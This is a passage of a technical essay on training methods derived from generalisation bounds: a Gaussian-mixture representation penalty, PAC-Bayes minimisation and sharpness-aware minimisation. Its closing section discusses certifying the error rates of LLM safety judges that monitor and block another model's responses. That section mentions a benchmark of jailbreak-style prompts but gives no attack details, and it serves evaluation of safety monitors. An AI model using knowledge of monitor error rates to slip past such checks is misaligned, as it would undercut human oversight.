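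The mixture-prior method penalises representations instead of weights because training produces only one set of weights, which is too little to estimate a complexity term that averages over many possible sets. Each batch of 128 images, by contrast, yields 128 representations. Dziugaite and Roy could still optimise a PAC-Bayes bound on weights directly, because they had chosen a posterior with a known formula.

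### One Gaussian, then one per class

The method builds on the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi, Fischer, Dillon and Murphy introduced in 2017. The information bottleneck looks for a representation $U$ of the input $X$ that maximises

$$I(U;Y) - \beta\, I(U;X),$$

where $Y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets the price of keeping information about the input. For a large network, $I(U;X)$ is hard to compute, so VIB replaces it with an upper bound.

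In VIB, the encoder turns each input $x$ into a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu_x$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_x$ for every coordinate. Training draws $U$ from this distribution, and the decoder predicts the label from $U$. The loss is

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_x, \sigma_x^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, 1)\big),$$

and each coordinate adds $\frac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$ nats to the KL divergence. On average over inputs, the divergence equals $I(U;X)$ plus the divergence from the overall distribution of representations to the standard Gaussian. The penalty therefore discourages information about the input, but it also pulls separate classes together, like the two clusters in the earlier example.

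In their 2023 paper, Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced the fixed prior with a data-dependent one. Their method, category-dependent VIB, uses a separate Gaussian for each class, so a class can be centred away from zero without penalty. But one class may contain several kinds of image. If the ducks and ostriches in CIFAR10's bird class form two clusters, a single Gaussian must either pull them together or be wide enough to cover both.

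The 2025 method gives each class a mixture of 20 Gaussians as its prior. The best prior for a set of distributions is their average, as it was for posteriors over models. The encoder outputs one Gaussian per image, so the ideal prior for the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR10 class would be a mixture of 5,000 Gaussians. The 20 components approximate that mixture.

### The algorithm

Each component $m$ of a class's prior has a weight $\alpha_m$, a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance for every coordinate. Sefidgaran and colleagues train the prior and the network together:

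1. Initialise the components. Pass a large batch of training images through the encoder before training begins. For each class, pick one image's representation mean at random as the first component's mean. Pick each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest mean already picked. Give all components equal weight.
2. Compute the responsibilities. For each image in a new batch, let $\mathrm{KL}_m$ be the divergence from its Gaussian to component $m$ of its class. The component's responsibility for the image is $\gamma_m = \alpha_m e^{-\mathrm{KL}_m} / \sum_k \alpha_k e^{-\mathrm{KL}_k}$.
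3. Update the network. Add $\beta$ times the penalty $-\ln\sum_m \alpha_m e^{-\mathrm{KL}_m}$ to the cross-entropy loss and take a gradient step.
4. Update the prior. Average the batch's representation means, weighted by responsibility, and move each component's mean 1% of the way towards the result. Update the component weights at the same rate and the variances at 0.05%, then add a little random noise to the means and variances.
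5. Return to the second step with the next batch.

The procedure resembles expectation-maximisation, the standard way to fit a Gaussian mixture to a fixed set of points, except that here the points move because the encoder is also being trained.

Suppose a class has two equally weighted components in one dimension, centred at 0 and 4, and an image's representation is centred at 1. All the variances are 1. The representation's divergences from the two components are 0.5 and 4.5 nats, so the responsibilities are 98% and 2%, and the penalty is 1.17 nats. Its gradient pulls the representation towards each component in proportion to the responsibilities, so almost entirely towards 0. The component at 0 also moves slightly towards the representation. Over many batches, the representations of each class gather into clusters.

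### The likeness to attention

The method works best in a lossy version, which adds noise to the representation when computing the penalty but gives the decoder the original representation. This version follows the lossy form of the bound. For a representation with $d$ coordinates, the noise variance is about $\sqrt{d}/2$ per coordinate, which is 4 for the 64 coordinates in the experiments.

With this noise, the part of the divergence that depends on the means is $\|\mu_x-\mu_m\|^2/\sqrt d$. Expanding the square gives

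$$\gamma_m \propto b_m \exp\!\left(\frac{2\langle \mu_x, \mu_m\rangle}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $b_m$ combines the component's weight, the length of its mean and the match between the variances. Sefidgaran and colleagues print the exponent without the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the comparison with attention.

Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, use attention to set how much each part of the input influences another. Attention takes the inner product of a query vector with each of several key vectors, divides by $\sqrt d$, exponentiates, and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the mixture method, the representation is the query and the component means are the keys. Unlike ordinary attention, the method gives each component its own weight and has no learned matrices for producing queries and keys.

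The penalty's resemblance to attention is not evidence that it improves generalisation. Sefidgaran and colleagues write that attention emerges naturally from their procedure, but any mixture of Gaussians with equal variances produces the exponential of an inner product, and the $\sqrt d$ comes from their choice of noise.

### What the experiments found

Sefidgaran and colleagues tested a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and a small network with four convolutional layers. The decoder was a single linear layer. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data, five times for each penalty and each tested value of $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The table gives the best average test accuracy for each penalty, in per cent. USPS contains handwritten digits, and INTEL contains photographs of six kinds of landscape.

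| Network and data | No penalty | VIB | Category-dependent VIB | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR10 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Small network, USPS | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| Small network, INTEL | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR100 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

The penalties rank in the same order in every row. For the small network on CIFAR10, a single Gaussian adds 1.4 points, one Gaussian per class adds another 2.3, and the mixture adds 3.2 more. For ResNet18 on CIFAR100, the mixture accounts for 3.4 of the 4.3 points gained.

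The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. It also describes no separate validation set for choosing $\beta$, and reports the best test accuracy for each penalty. This favours the penalties over the unpenalised network, which has no $\beta$ to choose. If ten values of $\beta$ all had the same true accuracy, and the five-run averages varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of the ten averages would be about 0.5 points too high. An effect of that size could explain VIB's gains with ResNet18, but not the mixture's gains of 2.4 and 4.3 points.

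The low baselines are a bigger problem. With common training recipes, a ResNet18 adapted to small images reaches roughly 95% on CIFAR10 and over 75% on CIFAR100. Even Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network reached 85.75% on CIFAR10 without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, slightly more than the pretrained ResNet18 with the mixture penalty. Sefidgaran and colleagues note that the pretraining already included regularisation and augmentation, so a new penalty has less visible effect. That may explain the smaller gain on CIFAR10, but it doesn't explain the low accuracy. Their list of training settings includes no augmentation or weight decay. Both reduce overfitting, so the mixture penalty may add much less to a network that already uses them.

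### Where the code departs from the theorem

The theorem's description length covers the representations of $n$ training examples and $n$ unseen ones. The code penalises only the training half, because the unseen examples aren't available during training. This omission matters most when the network memorises. Suppose it memorises random labels for two classes and places its training representations in clusters at $+4$ and $-4$, with variance 1. If each class's prior matches its cluster, the training penalty is zero, the lowest possible value. But half of the unseen examples land in the wrong cluster, and each of these adds $8^2/2 = 32$ nats to the description length. The unseen half therefore adds an average of 16 nats, or 23 bits, per training example, which would make the full bound vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

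Sefidgaran and colleagues also say that the learned prior slightly violates the theorem's symmetry condition, and they use the moving averages and noise partly to reduce its dependence on the training data. They may be too cautious, because a prior with one distribution per class satisfies the condition even if the distributions come from the training images, provided nobody uses the sampled representations themselves to choose it. Fitting the prior too closely to the training images does increase the description length of the unseen examples, a term the code leaves out.

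The paper also gives a relaxed theorem for priors that do violate the condition, but the relaxation is very small. It requires a weaker symmetry condition to hold except with probability $\delta$, and unless $\delta$ is extremely small, it adds about $2 - \ln(1/\delta)/n$ to the bound. With 50,000 examples and $\delta$ at one in a million, this term is almost exactly 2, which alone makes the bound vacuous. To reduce the term to 0.1, $\delta$ would have to be about $e^{-95{,}000}$.

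The KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no exact formula, so the code averages an upper and a lower bound. In the one-dimensional example, the bounds are 1.17 and 0.66 nats, and their average is 0.92, while the true value is 0.76. With 64 coordinates, the lossy version's lower bound is $-9.8$ nats even when a representation exactly matches the only component and the true divergence is zero, so the average is $-4.9$. This offset is constant and doesn't affect training, but the penalty's value isn't a description length.

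The weight $\beta$ also departs from the bound, which implies how much description length should count against training error. Cross-entropy in bits is at least as large as the error rate, since a wrong prediction gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. For a network with almost no training errors, minimising the bound would therefore give the penalty about twice the weight of the cross-entropy, if both are averages over images and the penalty is as large for the unseen half as for the training half. Sefidgaran and colleagues tried only weights up to 1 and kept the one that gave the best test accuracy.

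They plot the bound for a range of assumed description lengths, but they don't report the bound or the description length for any trained network. The bound could easily be vacuous for these networks. In the earlier example, two equally common clusters per class were enough to make it vacuous, at 2 bits per training example, and 20 well-separated clusters would take 8.6 bits. The lossy version can use fewer bits by merging clusters, but this adds some distortion. They also don't report training accuracy, so the results don't show whether the penalty reduced the generalisation gap, which is what the bound limits.

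### Would ordinary clustering do as well?

Gaussian-mixture priors were in use before this bound. Blanchard (2026) notes in *ProtoGMVAE* that researchers had already proposed them for clustering and classification with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. According to *The VampPrior Mixture Model* (2025), earlier clustering methods of this kind need a number of clusters close to the expected number of classes, and a poor initialisation can spoil their results. Sefidgaran and colleagues also acknowledge that a suitable number of components is hard to know in advance, and suggest tuning it.

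When the components are well separated, the lossy penalty is close to an ordinary clustering penalty. It is roughly a multiple of the squared distance between a representation and the nearest component mean of its class, plus terms for the component's weight and the variances. The k-means clustering algorithm minimises the same squared distance. A useful ablation would therefore remove the other terms and keep only the squared distance, with the same 20 centres per class, initialisation, update rates and number of tuning trials. If accuracy stayed the same, clustering alone would explain the improvement. The bound might still have suggested the idea, but the training method wouldn't need its KL terms or mixture weights.

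Another experiment would vary only the number of components, from 1 to 20. The comparison with category-dependent VIB doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture, because the mixture results also rely on the lossy noise. Sefidgaran and colleagues observed that without the noise, the mixture still did better than both older penalties and worse than the lossy version, but they don't say by how much.

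One could test the bound itself by measuring the full description length of every trained network, with held-back images as the unseen half. The sweep over $\beta$ already produces many networks for each penalty. If the bound explains the improvement, networks with shorter descriptions should have smaller generalisation gaps, even when they were trained with different penalties. If the gap correlates only with the description length of the training half, or with that of neither half, the improvement must have another cause. The experiment should also include networks trained with augmentation and weight decay, to show whether the penalty helps when the baseline is strong.

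### A follow-up with several encoders

In *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring*, Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi (2025) extend the method to several encoders that can't communicate. Each encoder receives a different view of the same object, such as an image from its own camera, and a central decoder combines their representations. The new bound gets tighter when representations from different views are correlated, which suggests that encoders may generalise better if they extract some of the same information.

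A separate mixture for each view works against this because it penalises shared information once per view. Suppose two cameras both reveal which of 20 equally common clusters an object belongs to. Two separate mixtures give a penalty of $2\ln 20$, or 6.0 nats. A joint mixture can learn that the two cluster labels always match, reducing the penalty to 3.0 nats. However, a joint mixture needs a weight for every combination of components. With 20 components per view and eight views, that is 25.6 billion weights for each class, so an engineer would have to use far fewer components.

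Sefidgaran and colleagues report that the joint penalty did better than both no penalty and a separate VIB penalty for each view in every configuration they tested, with two to eight views. VIB uses a single Gaussian instead of a mixture and also treats the views separately, so comparing the joint mixture with separate mixtures would test more directly whether redundancy helps. The same three researchers developed both methods, so the follow-up isn't an independent replication. They have published the code for the original method, so another group could run the missing ablations without rebuilding it.

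## What do other training methods derived from bounds show?

The mixture-prior method uses only part of its bound as a penalty. Other researchers have minimised an entire PAC-Bayes bound, or built training methods around one idea from a bound, such as tolerance to noise in the weights.

### Minimising a PAC-Bayes bound

In their MNIST experiments, Dziugaite and Roy gave every weight its own normal distribution, with means $w$ and variances $s$, and used gradient descent to minimise

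$$\text{average training loss} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(w,s)\,\|\,\mathcal N(w_0,\lambda I)\big) + c}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The prior is centred on $w_0$, the random weights from which ordinary training started. The small term $c$ accounts for the confidence level and the choice of the prior's variance $\lambda$. Each step draws one set of weights from the current distribution, computes the gradient at those weights, and updates the distribution's means and variances. Larger variances usually lower the KL divergence but raise the training loss.

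Dziugaite and Roy started from networks already trained in the ordinary way. Another 200,000 steps produced the certificates of 16% to 23% mentioned earlier but raised the test error by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points. The original weights still lay well inside the final distribution. The procedure therefore mostly measured how much noise a good network tolerates and did not find a better one.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, improved both the objective and the prior. Write $c$ for $(\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/2n$. The usual objective, $L_S + \sqrt c$, is loose when errors are rare, so they also tried

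$$\left(\sqrt{L_S + c} + \sqrt c\right)^2.$$

For a training error of 2% and $c = 0.001$, the bound is 3.1% instead of 5.2%. Some networks used a random prior, and others used a split-sample prior, learned by ordinary training on part of the data. The table gives results for the new objective, in per cent.

| Network, data and prior | Certificate as printed | Certificate recalculated | Test error, noisy network | Test error, prior's centre | Test error, ordinary training |
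|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, random | 31.6 | 31.6 | 9.2 | 87.9 | 1.5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, learned from 50% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, random | 21.7 | 21.7 | 5.1 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, learned from 50% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 15 layers, CIFAR10, learned from 50% | 21.7 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.1 |
| 15 layers, CIFAR10, learned from 70% | 18.1 | 20.6 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

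The printed certificates for learned priors appear to be too low. In the bound, $n$ should be the number of examples not used to learn the prior, which is 15,000 in the last row, but the printed values fit the formula only if $n$ is the size of the full training set. The recalculated column uses the correct $n$ and assumes that the printed KL divergences per example were also divided by the size of the full set. The recalculated certificates are still far better than those of Dziugaite and Roy.

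Most of that improvement comes from the learned prior. The noisy network is barely more accurate than the prior's centre, so ordinary training did nearly all the learning, and minimising the bound certified the result. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) argues that on harder tasks such as CIFAR10, the approach becomes equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, but with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes.

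With a random prior, a network can learn by minimising the bound, but this lowers accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observe that the KL term tends to dominate training and keep the posterior close to the prior. The way they rescale the loss may be part of the reason. The theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, so they cap the cross-entropy at 11.5 nats and divide it by 11.5, which gives the KL term much more weight relative to the original loss.

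The weighting of the KL term that gives the best guarantee does not give the most accurate model. Greatly reducing this weight improved the test error of the convolutional network with a random prior from 5.1% to 3.1%, but raised its certificate from 21.7% to 28.2%. An older objective, which adds only a tenth of the KL divergence per example, gave the loosest certificate in all ten settings with normally distributed weights. In each of those settings, it also gave the lowest, or equal lowest, test error of the noisy network.

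The bound was still useful for choosing settings. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, settings with lower certificates also tended to have lower test errors, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues could choose their settings without a separate validation set. Training for 1,000 passes also did not cause overfitting, which fits the idea that the KL term acts as a regulariser.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

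Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights move a short distance. If the loss near a minimum is $50w^2$, moving the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5. If the loss is $0.5w^2$, the same move raises it by 0.005. A PAC-Bayes bound with noise in the weights favours the flatter minimum, because the training loss there stays low under the noise.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, used this idea to justify a training method known as SAM. The argument has three steps:

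1. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the population risk of a network with normal noise in its weights, given its average training loss under the same noise.
2. If noise doesn't lower the population risk on average, the bound also covers the network without noise.
3. Nearly all the noise falls within some distance $\rho$ of the trained weights, so the worst training loss within that distance can replace the average.

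With high probability, this gives

$$L_{\mathcal D}(w) \le \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L_S(w+\epsilon) + h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. SAM minimises the first term and replaces $h$ with ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights.

The theorem does not give a usable guarantee for a large network. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proves a similar bound with an explicit complexity term. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, that term is 1.9 times the largest possible loss even when the weight vector is as short as the typical noise vector, and it grows as the weight vector gets longer.

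To make an update, SAM first computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then computes the gradient at this point, returns to the original weights and updates them with this second gradient. Because of the extra gradient, each update takes about twice as much computation as usual.

Foret and colleagues tested SAM against strong baselines. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, they chose $\rho$ using a validation set, averaged results over five runs, and let ordinary training run for up to twice as many passes as SAM. The table gives test errors in per cent for some of these comparisons.

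| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR10, basic augmentation | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10, strong augmentation, long training | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR100, strong augmentation, long training | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR100, strong augmentation | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, best result | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, best result | 20.3 | 18.4 |

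SAM's gains are larger than the reported uncertainty in nearly every comparison, and they persist in networks that already use heavy regularisation. On ImageNet, they also depend on training for long enough. ResNet-50 had an error of 22.5% after 100 passes with SAM, slightly worse than the 22.3% it had after 200 passes of ordinary training, which took about the same computation. When both budgets were doubled, SAM's error was 0.9 percentage points lower.

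SAM also helped when some training labels were wrong. After Foret and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR10 training labels, accuracy on clean test images was 93.4% with SAM and 68.8% with ordinary training. In a separate experiment, SAM reduced the largest curvature of the training loss from about 24 to 1.0, so it found flatter minima.

### Why the bound does not explain the gains

The bound's derivation starts from the average loss under random noise, and replacing that average with the worst case can only loosen the bound. SAM loosens it further by computing the worst change to the weights separately for each small batch. Different batches can have different worst directions, so the average of their worst losses is at least as high as the worst loss on the whole training set.

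For a given amount of noise, the bound therefore favours random noise, followed by SAM on the full training set and then SAM on small batches. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared all three on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. Random noise helped only marginally, and SAM on the full training set did not improve generalisation substantially. Only SAM with batches of 128 did, so choosing the method the bound favours would have lost most of the benefit.

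Andriushchenko and Flammarion solved SAM's inner problem more accurately by replacing the single step towards the worst nearby point with ten smaller ones, but this didn't noticeably improve test error either. Batch normalisation depends on batch size, but they ruled it out as the source of small batches' benefit because small batches still helped in networks that used a different kind of normalisation.

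Foret and colleagues found that sharpness measured on small batches predicts the generalisation gap better than sharpness measured on the full training set, so one could argue that a better theorem would use the small-batch measure. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, this measure ranked SAM and ordinary training correctly when both used the same batch size, but not across batch sizes. A SAM network trained with batches of 1,024 was flatter than an ordinary network trained with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR100.

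Rescaling the weights causes a different problem, which Dinh and colleagues described in 2017. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the network's predictions the same but makes the network sharper, because adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight now doubles the unit's contribution instead of increasing it by 10%.

In 2021, Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness, which avoids this problem by accounting for the size of each weight. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested such measures, mostly on transformers. They did not correlate well with generalisation, and correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate, which could itself improve or worsen generalisation. In several cases, sharper networks had lower error on data from a different distribution, a reversal like the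 one described earlier for mixup.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found three kinds of case. In the first, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do the networks that sharpness-minimising algorithms find. In the third, some of the flattest networks generalise badly but the algorithms still find ones that generalise well, so flatness alone can't explain the algorithms' success.

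The PAC-Bayes bound also depends on the size of the weights, so evidence against sharpness alone doesn't refute it. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) made this point after finding that small networks trained on random labels could be less sharp than those trained on true labels. Sharpness and weight size together explained many more of the paper's observations than sharpness alone. But including weight size doesn't explain why random noise, which the bound supports using, helps so much less than SAM on small batches.

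Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that SAM changes which of many well-fitting solutions gradient descent reaches. They prove this for diagonal linear networks, in which the weight on each input feature is built from its own few trained parameters. For a certain class of problems, SAM's solution generalises better than gradient descent's, and computing the worst change separately for each example strengthens the effect. The proof does not use a PAC-Bayes bound, but it covers only a much simpler model than the networks in the experiments.

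### Penalties from bounds on stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using one batch of examples at a time. The mutual information between the final weights and the training data can be infinite, so *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) analyses an imaginary copy of the training run that applies the same updates but adds Gaussian noise at each step. The noise limits the information that the copy's final weights contain about the training data, and the bound adds a term for how much the noise changes the losses.

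Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, simplified this bound. After choosing the best noise level, they obtain

$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac32\left(\frac{R^2T}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T \lambda_t^2\,\mathbb E[V_t]\cdot \mathbb E[\mathrm{tr}\,H]\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of updates, $\lambda_t$ is the learning rate, and $R$ reflects how widely the loss varies. The gradient dispersion $V_t$ measures how far the batch gradients spread around their mean. The trace $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the loss's curvature in every direction at the final weights. As with SAM, the result assumes that noise doesn't lower the population risk.

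Halving either the dispersion at every step or the final curvature reduces this bound by 21%. Wang and Mao propose a method for each:

- Dynamic gradient clipping shortens gradients during training to reduce their dispersion.
- Gaussian model perturbation adds random noise to the weights and penalises the resulting rise in the training loss, which favours flat minima.

In Wang and Mao's experiments, dispersion fell and then rose during training. The network appeared to learn general patterns before the lowest point and memorise examples after it. They report that clipping reduced the memorisation, and that Gaussian model perturbation performed about as well as the best regularisation methods of the time.

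These results show that the methods can be useful, but the bound itself is a doubtful guide to choosing training settings. It seems to imply that the learning rate should be low, although several earlier studies found that high ones help generalisation. Wang and Mao acknowledge this conflict, and they found that raising the learning rate moves the bound's two parts in opposite directions. Lowering the batch size has a similar effect.

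Peng and colleagues found that Wang and Mao's 2022 bound moved the wrong way as batch size changed, and they traced the failure to the part based on dispersion. The part based on flatness followed the generalisation gap to some extent. Clipping, which comes from the dispersion part, therefore has weaker theoretical support than the method based on flatness, even if it improves results in practice.

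The results for Gaussian model perturbation also seem to conflict with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that random noise barely helps. But Wang and Mao give the rise in loss its own adjustable weight, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion only added noise before computing each gradient. Testing both methods on the same networks, with equal tuning, would show whether that weight matters.

### When is a bound the reason that a method works?

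A bound can lead researchers to a useful method, as it did with SAM, even if it does not explain why the method works. An engineer who accepts the wrong explanation may try to improve the method by changing the wrong part.

Three findings together would support the claim that a bound explains a method's success: the quantity that the method penalises falls, the generalisation gap falls with it, and control methods that leave the quantity unchanged don't help. The networks compared should have similar training losses, because a penalty could otherwise shrink the gap just by making the network fit its training data less well. The experiment also needs a measure of the penalised quantity that rescaling the weights doesn't alter.

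Suppose noise of a fixed size raises a network's training loss by 0.4. A new penalty reduces that rise to 0.1, and the gap between training and test error falls from 10 points to 6. This is consistent with the bound, but the penalty may also have slowed training or made the updates more random. A control could add the same randomness to the updates while leaving the rise in loss at 0.4. If the gap falls to 6 points, the randomness explains the improvement, but if it stays at 10, the case for the bound is much stronger.

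None of these methods has passed the full test. The Gaussian-mixture regulariser has not been put through the first stage, because Sefidgaran and colleagues didn't report the description lengths of their trained networks. With a random prior, minimising a PAC-Bayes bound reduces the KL divergence, but weakening the KL penalty lowers the test error. SAM still needs measurements of the training loss under random noise and the size of the weights, for all the variants that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared. If training with random noise reduces these quantities as much as SAM on small batches does, but leaves a larger generalisation gap, then they don't explain why SAM works.

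## Can a bound certify a safety classifier better than a held-out test?

AI developers increasingly use one language model, called a judge, to check another. The judge reads a prompt and a response and labels them safe or unsafe, and the system may then block the response. People can label only a small share of these exchanges, and often only a few, so a guarantee on the judge's error rate would be useful. Lamb and colleagues compute such guarantees from the judge's training examples, using a version of the Occam bound. The obvious alternative is to hold back some of the labelled examples and test the judge on them.

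### The risk and its generator

The certificate covers exchanges from one particular source. A prompt $x$ comes from a fixed distribution, a generator $G$ (the model that the judge monitors) writes a response $y$, and $z^*(x,y)$ is the correct label. The risk of a judge $h$ is

$$L_G(h) = \Pr\big[h(x,y) \ne z^*(x,y)\big].$$

The generator's weights, sampling settings and system prompt must stay the same between certification and deployment, and so must the distribution of prompts, which can include attacks. One of the benchmarks, Egida, consists of attempts to make models give harmful answers.

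BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, contains responses from a single model, Alpaca-7B, so a certificate computed on it bounds a judge's errors only on that model's responses. To cover a new model, Lamb and colleagues suggest recomputing the certificate on labelled responses from that model. But the judge is already fixed by then, so the new examples amount to a held-out test.

The risk also counts missed harmful responses and false alarms equally. If only 5% of responses are unsafe, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 5%, lower than any error certificate in the paper. With either method, an engineer can certify the rate of missed harmful responses separately, but then only the unsafe examples count towards the sample size.

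### Fine-tuning in 80 bits

Lamb and colleagues start from existing judges, so the codeword only has to describe what fine-tuning changed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the standard way to fine-tune with few trainable parameters, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. These matrices still take too many bits to describe. On BeaverTails, the LoRA codewords took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, or 2.7 to 93 bits per training example.

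A more compact method, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix into its main directions, keeps those directions fixed, and trains a few numbers that control a fixed random adjustment along them. In its most compact form, all the matrices in a layer share the same numbers. With one number per layer, fine-tuning the 32-layer judge Llama Guard 3 8B requires training 32 numbers.

Storing the numbers at 2 bits each takes 64 bits, but the decoder also needs a scale to convert the stored values, which are $-1$, 0 and $+1$, back into weights. A separate 16-bit scale for every layer adds 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for the entire model, which reduces the total to $64 + 16 = 80$ bits. They call this version LoRA-GT.

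Sharing a scale makes the rounding coarser. If the scale is just large enough to represent the largest number without clipping, every number less than a third of that size rounds to zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore search for a smaller scale, which clips a few large numbers but keeps more of the small ones. Across 60 fine-tuned judges at 2 bits, this search cut the average rise in training error caused by rounding from 12.5 to 6.5 percentage points. At 4 bits, rounding added less than one point with either scale.

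The best precision depends on the amount of data. On the two smaller benchmarks, 2 bits gave the better average certificate, while 4 bits did better on the two larger ones because the extra bits add little to the bound when spread over so many examples.

### Five judges on four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five judges, two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They computed each certificate on the full training set at 95% confidence and measured test error on separate examples. The table gives the range over the five judges in rounded percentages.

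| Benchmark | Training examples | Test examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 196 | 8.7–11.2 | 14.3–20.4 | 36.0–39.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 336 | 8.0–11.6 | 13.4–20.2 | 25.8–30.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 1,925 | 10.6–11.8 | 13.9–28.2 | 17.8–32.2 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 33,396 | 14.0–14.6 | 16.2–21.3 | 16.9–22.6 |

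Standard LoRA's certificate was vacuous in every case. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and loss. Half of these use the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label, and so also penalises misplaced confidence.

These results are strong for a bound computed on training data. On BeaverTails, the certificates are at most 1.8 percentage points above the measured test errors. Even with 792 examples, they are well below 50%.

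But on BeaverTails, choosing between the two methods by certificate would mean picking the less accurate classifier every time. LoRA-GT's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, the error rates were 21.3% and 14.6%, a gap of about 67,000 more wrong labels per million exchanges. Most of the loss in accuracy was present before rounding, so it comes mainly from training so few numbers.

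The certificate favours LoRA-GT because LoRA's description is too long for the bound to limit its error. That is no evidence that LoRA's error is high, and the test results show that it isn't.

### The same judges under a held-out test

The benchmarks' test examples can also provide guarantees. The next table gives 95% limits for Llama Guard 3 8B, calculated from the reported test errors. The limits for LoRA account for choosing the best of nine versions, because the paper reports LoRA's lowest test error. All figures are percentages.

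| Benchmark | LoRA-GT, certificate | LoRA-GT, held-out limit | LoRA, held-out limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 38.2 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.9 | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 23.5 | 19.1 | 12.5 |
| BeaverTails | 20.0 | 18.6 | 14.5 |

The held-out limits are lower on every benchmark, although the test sets are much smaller than the training sets. Under the held-out test, the more accurate judge has the better guarantee, which reverses the choice between the methods.

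A held-out test uses examples that a developer would otherwise have used for training, but on Egida, training on them too would tighten the bound only slightly. Adding the 196 test examples to the 792 training examples would reduce the simple codebook margin for an 80-bit change from 20.4 to 18.3 points.

### Why the margins differ so much

Suppose a judge makes 127 errors on 792 examples, an error rate of 16.0%. If those examples were held out, Hoeffding's inequality adds

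$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 792}} = 0.043,$$

or 4.3 percentage points. If the judge trained on them, the bound must also cover its codeword. An 80-bit file needs 11 more bits to mark where it ends, for a total of 91, and the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{91\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2 \times 792}} = 0.204.$$

The actual files are slightly longer, because they also record a random seed and which settings the engineer chose.

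Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula. In its simplest form, it is a limit on the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads at the training error rate and one at the true error rate:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S \,\|\, L_G\big) \le \frac{B\ln 2 + \ln\big((2+\sqrt{2n})/\delta\big)}{n}.$$

Here $B$ is the codeword length in bits, and the bound is the largest $L_G$ that satisfies the inequality. Lamb and colleagues report that Hoeffding-type certificates were about 1.5 points looser on average. In the example, the formula reduces the margin from 20.4 to 18.8 points.

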